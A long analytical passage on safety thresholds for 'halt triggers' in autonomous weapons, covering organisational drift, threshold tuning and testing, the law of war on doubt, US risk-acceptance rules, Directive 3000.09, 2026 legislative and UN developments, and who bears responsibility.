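Individual crews account for only part of the drift, since engineers, inspectors and commanders could notice it. Theories of organizational accidents try to explain why they often don't.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and later worked for the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003. In both cases, NASA had known about the fatal defect for years. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in Challenger's boosters, and foam had been breaking off the fuel tanks and hitting the shuttles. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how engineers came to accept such defects, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Some signals of danger were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual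 to recur. Others became routine, which seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

This could happen without anyone hiding anything. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before each launch, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, and each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. Vaughan adds that people who had followed all the rules believed they had done everything possible for safety. In a unit with a halt trigger, the equivalent would be a series of signed approvals, each raising the threshold slightly and citing the lack of accidents since the previous one.

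Scott Snook's theory of practical drift, from his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), is about rules that people stop following. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s patrolling northern Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters, according to a 1997 report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress. The crew of an Air Force AWACS radar plane was supposed to monitor helicopters in the area but did not think this was its job, according to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. One officer told investigators that "no one is responsible" for tracking the helicopters.

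In Snook's account, each unit had gradually adapted the rules to its own daily work while assuming that the others still followed the original ones. The adaptations did no harm until the units suddenly depended on each other. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) draws a parallel with the Gettysburg shootdown. Leveson, Allen and Storey interpret the Black Hawk case more broadly, as a failure to control safety at every level of the organization.

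In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described workers as constantly trying small variations in how they do their jobs. These variations would have no common direction on their own, but two pressures, the wish to save effort and management's wish to save money, push them towards the boundary of safe operation. Backup defences make this worse in one respect, because breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each used up some of the safety margin without being able to see what the others had done.

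These theories overlap, but an investigator would look for different evidence under each. Vaughan's predicts that officials approve the changes, so the drift should be visible in the paperwork. Snook's predicts that the written setting is correct but each battery has its own practice, which becomes dangerous when crews or aircraft move between batteries. Rasmussen's predicts that drift follows workload, speeding up in understaffed units and slowing when a second operator arrives.

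The remedies also differ. Stricter obedience to procedure might have helped the AWACS crew, but it was part of the trouble at NASA. Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a larger safety margin and use it up. This counts against setting the threshold low at the factory to allow for later drift, an option that appeals to many designers. The drift model supports the same conclusion, because the starting threshold has no effect on where it settles.

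The evidence for drift rests heavily on accidents that researchers explained afterwards. Organizations that relaxed a rule without consequence are rarely studied, so it's hard to say how often drift ends badly. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but because the simulation implements Rasmussen's theory, it mainly shows that the theory is coherent.

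### Loosening by order

People in authority sometimes loosen limits deliberately. According to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, The New York Times found that the Israeli military changed its rules immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 to let mid-ranking officers order strikes on a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* adds that the targets included relatively low-level members of Hamas. The army confirmed to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement and said it had consistently followed the law.

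The case shows how an ordered change differs from drift, although a limit on civilian deaths is not an anomaly threshold. The change began at a known time, its terms were stated, and someone had the authority to make and reverse it. That does not make it right, and an order can loosen a limit much further and faster than drift would. This one contributed to an estimated death toll of more than 15,000 in two months, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. Logs and audits can uncover drift, but the people who gave an order already know about it, and stopping it takes law, politics or a superior officer.

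The military later tightened some of the rules, but The Forward reports that its official tolerance for civilian casualties remained higher than before the war. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this was a deliberate decision or a failure to finish undoing an emergency measure. A commander who deliberately raises a halt trigger's threshold for a raid creates the same risk on a smaller scale, because the threshold may not be fully lowered afterwards. Drift can also result from ten orders that each raise the threshold slightly, if nobody ever considers the total.

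### When loosening is the right lesson

Crews may raise a threshold because it was too low. Rasmussen warns against treating every departure from the rules as an error. Even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, often for good reasons given their workload and the time available. Civil servants who want to halt work can do so by following every rule. A designer who has never seen the battery's radar in a dust storm may know less about the right setting than the crew does.

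One example is the trigger tuned for a base rate of 2%, which did more harm than good where the rate was 0.2%. If its crew follows the drift model's rule and discovers every miss, the threshold settles at 2.04, which cuts the expected loss per engagement from 0.085 to 0.041. The crew is right to raise the threshold, but should raise it further, to 2.61.

The other crew, which had a base rate of 2% and discovered one miss in ten, ended up at almost the same threshold. Only the product of the base rate and the discovery rate enters the balance equation, so the rule gives the same result whether anomalies are rare or just rarely discovered. Both crews see about 205 false halts and 10 known misses in 10,000 engagements. The higher threshold is an improvement for the crew with rare anomalies, but it raises the other crew's expected cost from 0.19 to 0.23.

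The number of correct halts indicates the base rate. The trigger set at about 2.03 halts correctly 97 times in 10,000 engagements if the base rate is 2%, but only about 10 times if it is 0.2%. Someone therefore has to find out what caused each halt before dismissing it as false, and a tired crew is likely to skip that step.

A second check is to audit engagements in which the trigger did not fire. At a base rate of 2% and a threshold of 2.03, about one in 94 of these contains a missed anomaly, so a random sample of 300 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If reviewers who could recognise an anomaly from the sensor and link records found none in the sample, the crew's claim that anomalies are rarer than the designer thought would be much more believable.

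### Catching drift and limiting it

The simplest remedy is to log every change to the threshold, including who made it, the reason and the software version. After Challenger, a presidential commission found that NASA's system for tracking anomalies had let flights continue with no record of waivers. To reveal routine re-authorization, the log would also need to include the score at each halt, how long the operator took, and what the operator decided. A cluster of two-second approvals for scores below 2.95 would then be fairly easy to recognise.

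Expiry, already suggested for raid presets, reverses changes that people forget to undo. In the drift model with one miss in ten discovered, returning the threshold to 1.45 every 800 engagements would keep it below about 1.75 on average, a level at which the trigger still catches 60% of anomalies. But expiry also resets thresholds that crews raised for good reason, and those crews will keep renewing them. If renewal takes one click, it will soon become as routine as NASA's decisions to fly. Requiring new evidence for each renewal, such as the share of halts since the last one that responded to real anomalies, would help.

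Injecting test anomalies addresses the cause of the drift, because every missed test is detected. Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems, required in many countries, that insert images of guns and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot an inserted image learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain.

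Injecting 100 anomalies would be enough to reveal serious drift in a halt trigger. A trigger still operating at 1.45 should detect about 71 of them, while one that has drifted to 2.03 should detect about 49. A gap that large is unlikely to occur by chance.

Tests could also correct the drift directly. Suppose the crew in the model discovers one real miss in ten, faces one test for every 100 engagements, and lowers the threshold by 20 steps after each test the trigger misses. The threshold then settles at 1.46, almost exactly the best value. With five tests per 100 engagements, it settles at 0.98, and the trigger halts 16% of normal engagements. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found a similar pattern in a mock mammography task, where people whose feedback understated their performance missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

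Unlike a test on luggage, a fake fault in a weapon during a real attack could stop the defence. Units would therefore have to run tests in quiet periods or on simulated tracks, and operators might learn that halts on quiet nights are only tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, and an injected anomaly that is too obvious would make both the trigger and its crew look better than they are.

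Near-miss records can collect missed anomalies that did no harm, perhaps across many units if a proposed U.S. incident repository is created. Their value depends on how people interpret them. At NASA, every safe landing after a foam strike strengthened the belief that foam was harmless. A unit that destroyed a drone while its own data link was down should record a missed anomaly, not evidence that the battery works well without the link. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to review whether engineers had been right to dismiss past anomalies.

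Such reviews are more credible when the reviewers don't depend on the people they are reviewing. Vaughan describes an internal safety organization at NASA that relied on the agency for its money and authority and could not run its own tests. An outside panel was independent but visited rarely, and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious. Reviewers of a halt trigger would need the raw logs and a budget that the battery's commander doesn't control, and would ideally include a pilot who has to fly past the battery. Their positions would also need to be permanent, because NASA hired more safety staff after Challenger and then cut them as money got tight and flights kept returning safely.

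## What law requires, who sets the threshold and who answers for it

A reviewer who suspects that a battery's threshold has drifted needs a standard besides last year's setting. The law of war supplies part of one, since it has rules for attackers who aren't sure what they are about to hit, though no treaty mentions anomaly scores.

### The rules on doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 52 sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, or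 that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The duty to cancel an attack resembles what a halt trigger does, but the Protocol's drafters had people in mind. If a data link fails and nobody knows, it is hard to argue that anything has become apparent, even if the weapon's software had enough evidence to detect the fault. A trigger alerts an operator to the fault. That doesn't make triggers compulsory, but Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and a state that switched off a working trigger near a town would struggle to show that leaving it on was not feasible.

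The Protocol requires less in the air and at sea. Article 49 confines most of these provisions to fighting that affects civilians on land, and elsewhere Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual (1994), a restatement of naval law by a group of experts, adds that an attacker in doubt must presume that an airliner is not helping the enemy. That presumption concerns how someone is using a known airliner, so it would have done little to protect Flight 655, which the crew of USS Vincennes mistook for an Iranian fighter.

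The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision reversed this. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision doesn't specify how strong that information must be.

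### Whether doubt can be a percentage

Some doubt remains in almost every attack, so the presumption can't apply to all of it. Britain and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia each gave a test for how much doubt is too much, but neither expressed it as a percentage. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only where "substantial doubt" remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In the Galić case (2003), the tribunal asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was military.

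Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue that no fixed percentage of certainty can serve as the legal threshold. They say the test is what a reasonable attacker would do in the same circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do, so an attacker may accept more doubt when more is at stake militarily. Adil Haque, in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and later work, defends a minimum level of certainty. He bases this minimum on the moral difference between killing civilians and failing to prevent other deaths, so military need alone can't lower it.

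The main question for a halt trigger is whether a commander may raise the threshold in a raid when civilians could be hit. There is a strong case for allowing it when a missile is heading for a ship with 200 sailors aboard, because a fixed level of certainty strict enough to protect a village might forbid the crew to defend themselves. But the Protocol already accounts for military advantage in its rule against excessive harm, which applies once the attacker has identified a military target. If the same advantage also excuses a weaker identification, it is counted twice, and civilians lose protection just when attackers most want to fire. The wording of Article 50 favours Haque because it contains no exception for important targets, while the British declaration favours Schmitt and Schauss.

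Whichever view is right, an engineer has to set a numerical threshold, because software halts at one score and fires at another. Schmitt and Schauss may still be right about people, since a human gunner can act on a reasonable belief that nobody ever quantifies.

### From doubt to a minimum sensitivity

The legal question is how likely the target is to be civilian, while the trigger estimates how likely the weapon's picture is to be wrong. One more quantity connects them. Let r be the highest chance of hitting a civilian that the law tolerates in a single attack, and c the chance that a target is civilian when an anomaly is present. If a weapon with a reliable picture never hits a civilian, which is generous, the chance that the next target is civilian is q × c, where q is again the probability of an anomaly. The trigger must therefore halt when

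q > r / c.

The table applies this to the earlier worked example (d′ = 2, base rate 2%), with c set to 30%. The values of r are invented, because no court or treaty has specified one.

| Tolerated chance of hitting a civilian | Halt when q is above | Highest lawful threshold | Anomalies caught | Normal engagements halted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.26 | 77% | 10% |
| 5% | 17% | 2.14 | 44% | 1.6% |
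| 20% | 67% | 3.29 | 10% | 0.05% |

If the law tolerates a 1% risk, the cost-based threshold of 1.45 is too high and the legal limit replaces it. If the law tolerates a 5% risk, 1.45 is lawful, but the raid preset of 2.60 is lawful only if the raid itself justifies tolerating a larger risk. Schmitt and Schauss would allow that justification in principle, but Haque would not.

A commander couldn't avoid these limits by averaging risk across attacks, because the law judges each attack on the information available at the time. With no trigger at all, the average chance of hitting a civilian in this example is 0.6%, which is below the limit in even the strictest row. But a score of 3.5 is information about one particular attack, and it still counts even if 9,999 other engagements hit no civilians.

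There may also be no legal minimum. If almost no civilians fly near the battery and c is only 2%, the chance of hitting one can't exceed 2%, however bad the sensors are. A law that allowed a 5% chance would then never require a halt.

The rules on doubt do not protect the many American aviators who were flying around USS Gettysburg. The presumptions in Articles 50 and 52 cover civilians and civilian objects, and a naval aviator is a combatant. Article 49 defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", so most of these rules don't address fire on one's own side. They address the problem that an army has little selfish reason to spare the enemy's civilians, while it has plenty of reason to spare its own pilots. Friendly forces depend instead on rules of engagement, military discipline and weapon safety standards. A trigger that meets only its legal minimum could therefore be far too insensitive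 to protect friendly aircrew, who are the people most likely to fly near the weapon.

### From developer to operator

Developers influence the threshold first, and probably most. They decide what the anomaly score measures and how good the detector is, and they usually choose the default setting and the limits within which anyone can change it. Testers then decide which anomalies to create, and therefore which faults the trigger is tested against.

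Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", and the United States conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. A legal reviewer who approves a weapon with a threshold of 1.45 may not have considered how it behaves at 2.60. The reviewer can make approval conditional on a range of settings, which seems the obvious choice for an adjustable trigger.

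Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain weapons before development starts and again before fielding. The 2023 version exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The battery at the air base would probably qualify for that exemption, while a loitering munition that searches for targets without supervision would not. So the weapons that most need a carefully chosen threshold in a raid may be fielded without senior officials examining that threshold.

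Outsiders can't tell what this review has required. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full process before the 2023 revision. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been through it. If a senior panel has ever asked how often a weapon halts, the answer has not been made public.

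The commander chooses a preset, if the design offers one, and decides where the weapon may fire and whether friendly aircraft will cross its path. The operator decides only about individual halts. By then, at least four other groups have had a chance to influence how many halts arrive and how many of them are true.

### Who may accept the risk

The American system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), can be used to decide who should sign for a threshold. It covers accidental deaths and damage of all kinds, including harm to friendly forces. Engineers grade each hazard by severity. The top grade, "catastrophic", includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more, so shooting down a $60 million jet is catastrophic even if both aviators eject safely. Engineers then combine severity with probability to get a risk level. Pentagon acquisition rules assign each level to an official who must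 accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it.

| Probability of a catastrophic accident | Level of risk | Who accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The executive responsible for a group of programmes |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | The programme manager |

The probabilities in the table come from an example in the standard's appendix, and a programme may use others if it justifies them. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users must also agree.

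In the worked example, a threshold of 1.45 misses 58 anomalies in 10,000 engagements. If one miss in ten destroys a friendly aircraft, the probability of destroying one is about 6 in 10,000 per engagement, which is a serious risk. At the raid preset of 2.60, the trigger misses 145 anomalies and the probability rises to about 15 in 10,000, which is a high risk. The risk changes from serious to high at a threshold of 2.0. Under these assumptions, a commander who selected the raid preset without advance approval from the service's top acquisition official would be taking a risk that only that official may accept.

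The unit of exposure matters as much as the threshold. The standard describes probability over the life of an item, and a battery that fights 100 engagements at 1.45 has about a 6% chance of destroying a friendly aircraft, which is a high risk even at the lower setting. A programme office could keep the decision at a lower level of authority by calculating the probability per engagement instead, so whoever checks the risk assessment should first ask which unit it uses.

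The standard also counts only accidents, and a drone that gets through because of a false halt would normally count as enemy action. Safety engineers therefore see most of the harm from missed anomalies and little of the harm from false halts, roughly the opposite of what a crew sees. The user representative can describe the harm from false halts, but represents the units that will operate the weapon. The standard does not guarantee representation for the pilots who have to fly past the weapon.

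A halt trigger also does not exempt the rest of the weapon from scrutiny. MIL-STD-882E grades software by how much control it has and how much harm it can do. Software that can kill must get the most rigorous analysis and testing, whether it acts entirely alone or leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene.

### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim at the time as "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2023 version keeps that aim. Its provision closest to a halt trigger requires a weapon to terminate an engagement or obtain operator input if it can't keep to its constraints, which include limits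 on time and area that match what the commander and operator intended.

That provision requires a halt but leaves open how certain the weapon must be that it has left its constraints. The directive sets no numerical threshold and no limit on missed anomalies or false halts. It uses phrases such as "sufficiently robust" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Just Security points out, the second phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is a fair reason not to set a single threshold in a policy that covers everything from ship guns to loitering munitions, but it doesn't explain why the policy doesn't require a threshold to be set and recorded for each weapon.

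In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks and break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A halt trigger could treat the scattering as an anomaly and halt the attack until an operator approves a new target, so that a person would have judged the attack that actually took place. If the threshold is high, the scattering might not trigger a halt.

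Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about these weapons, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

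The memorandum, which gives some idea of what a new version might contain, requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A halt trigger is one way to provide this, but the memorandum doesn't require the correction to come before the weapon fires. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance even outside intended operating conditions. A buyer who took that definition literally could mark a weapon down for halting when its sensors fail, although halting may be the right response.

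One clause of the memorandum bears directly on thresholds, requiring that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier could not then quietly push an update that made the trigger halt more or less often, provided someone in government recognised the change as material. The memorandum also makes commanders responsible and accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties and privacy and does not mention targeting.

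### Congress and the UN conference

Congress has been considering firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June. The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, and have fail-safes that let people take manual control. The weapons would also have to give their controllers enough monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

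None of this sets a sensitivity, but the records would make it much easier to judge a setting afterwards, especially if they included the anomaly score and the threshold in force. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Fifty units that each recorded two anomalies in 100 engagements could then pool their data and estimate a base rate from about a hundred anomalies.

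An obvious weakness of the draft is that it would assign the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two thirds. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon. It orders an update to the directive that considers many of the same issues, but it is less specific about them. In July, Liang said the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress, so they are better evidence of what legislators were willing to ask for than of what the law requires.

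The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They assigned a group of government experts to prepare a text over 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opposing states, including the United States and Russia, could block the mandate.

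*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts how, over a week of talks, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became one for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, the states were only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Swiss officials, whose ambassador had presided, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks.

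Even the treaty that the majority wanted might not have mentioned thresholds. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits on what autonomous weapons may target and on where and for how long they may operate, along with human supervision and the ability to switch them off in time. Other governments could check some of those limits by watching how a weapon behaves. A threshold is harder to verify because it is a number in software that the owner can change soon after an inspection. The owner also has reason to keep it secret, since knowing it would help an enemy.

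### Developers, commanders or outside rules

The case for letting developers set the threshold is that they understand the score. They have the test data, can measure d′, and know that 1.45 on one version of the software may mean something different on the next. They are also away from the fighting, so they won't change the setting out of fear after a bad week. But they don't know what flies over a particular base, and they answer to a customer who notices false halts. American law also limits their liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court largely shielded military contractors from liability for defective designs when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that the government didn't know about. If the contract specifies the threshold, responsibility for it mostly passes to the government.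 The disclosure condition still gives a supplier a reason to admit that its detector is poor.

The US government is also wary of letting companies decide how the military uses their products. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That dispute was about whether a weapon may use a model at all, a much larger question than where to set a halt trigger. But a supplier that insisted on a locked threshold could face a similar argument about who commands the weapon.

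Commanders have the best claim under the law of war to set the threshold, since Article 57 places its duties on those who plan and decide on attacks. They also know the threat and can move friendly aircraft out of the way. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp argue that commanders can't be held responsible when a weapon goes wrong if they can't control it or at least turn it off. By the same reasoning, a commander who has no say over sensitivity should not answer for it. The difficulty with letting commanders set the threshold is that people adjust thresholds poorly when the consequences of errors change, and the pilots and civilians harmed by a missed anomaly are usually outside the commander's unit.

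Outside rules can protect those people, because a legislature or a treaty conference doesn't depend on the crew's view of the risks. Horowitz, who led the update of the directive in 2022, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about force. In the same article, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, raised the main objection, that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. A threshold written into a statute would become outdated even faster, since any new version of the software could change what the number means.

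Outsiders can avoid that problem by limiting outcomes. Unlike a threshold of 1.45, a legal cap on the share of anomalies that a weapon may miss near civilian air routes would stay meaningful after the next update. Developers would then have to show which settings meet the cap, and commanders would choose among them. This division gives each group the decision it has the best information for. It doesn't settle what to do with a weapon that can't meet the cap without halting so often that it no longer defends anyone. The answer may be not to let it fire by itself in that place.

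A reorganization of the Pentagon could blur the division. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on plans for a new headquarters that would start operating by October 2027 and take over the military's scattered drone efforts. Its planners are to consult Congress about also giving it purchasing authority. A command that both bought and used autonomous weapons could quickly change a setting after a crew complained. But it would also be accepting the risk of its own weapons, unless testing and safety approval stayed with another office.

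### The last person in the chain

When a weapon halts and then fires on the wrong target, the log will contain the name of the operator who approved the shot. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers rather than the person using it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the automation left the crew with a confusing situation at a bad moment.

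A halt trigger hands over control in the same way, and making it more sensitive can make the problem worse. In the earlier illustration of crews waving halts through, a threshold of 1.45 led to 86 bad shots in 10,000 engagements. The trigger missed 58 of these, and operators approved the other 28, or about a third. At the more sensitive threshold of 0.5, the trigger missed only 13 of 125 bad shots, and operators approved the other 112, or 90%. Those override rates were invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. A supplier or ministry that wanted to avoid blame would have reason to choose a trigger that halts constantly, even though more people would be shot by mistake.

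Official statements can encourage this. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", and not with the software. The official was right that software can't be held responsible, but also said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, which doesn't fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the public believes that a human approves every shot, it will look for that human when something goes wrong.

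The usual reply is that military law already extends responsibility beyond the operator. Commanders answer for what their units do, and choosing a threshold is a choice about how to use a weapon, like choosing a bomb or an angle of attack. The Gettysburg investigation partly supports this, because it faulted the cruiser's captain and the admiral above him as well as the watch. Jensen and Sharp would also hold people responsible for bad interventions, such as wrongly stopping a weapon or making it act unlawfully, but not for interventions that were justifiable at the time. On that view, an operator who approved a shot after checking everything available should not be punished if the target turns out to be friendly.

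A commander who sets a threshold carelessly can be disciplined, but criminal liability is much harder to establish. Criminal command responsibility generally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A carelessly high threshold may lead to deaths without anyone committing a crime. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its data links had failed, and its targeting system had pointed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description of their target. A halt trigger could have reacted to these problems. The military found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and disciplined 16 of them. It brought no criminal charges because it considered the mistakes unintentional.

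Responsibility can also become too diffuse to enforce when many people share it. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq, only one officer faced a court martial, and the court acquitted him. At least as many people are involved in setting a threshold. The draft Senate bill's records of targeting data and logic would show what the weapon did, and logs of each change to the setting would show who made it, but neither would establish who was supposed to object. The risk acceptance rules come closer, because they require a named official to accept the danger before the weapon is used.

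Victims and their families have little chance of holding anyone liable in an American court. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system used by USS Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because they arose from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal responsibility.
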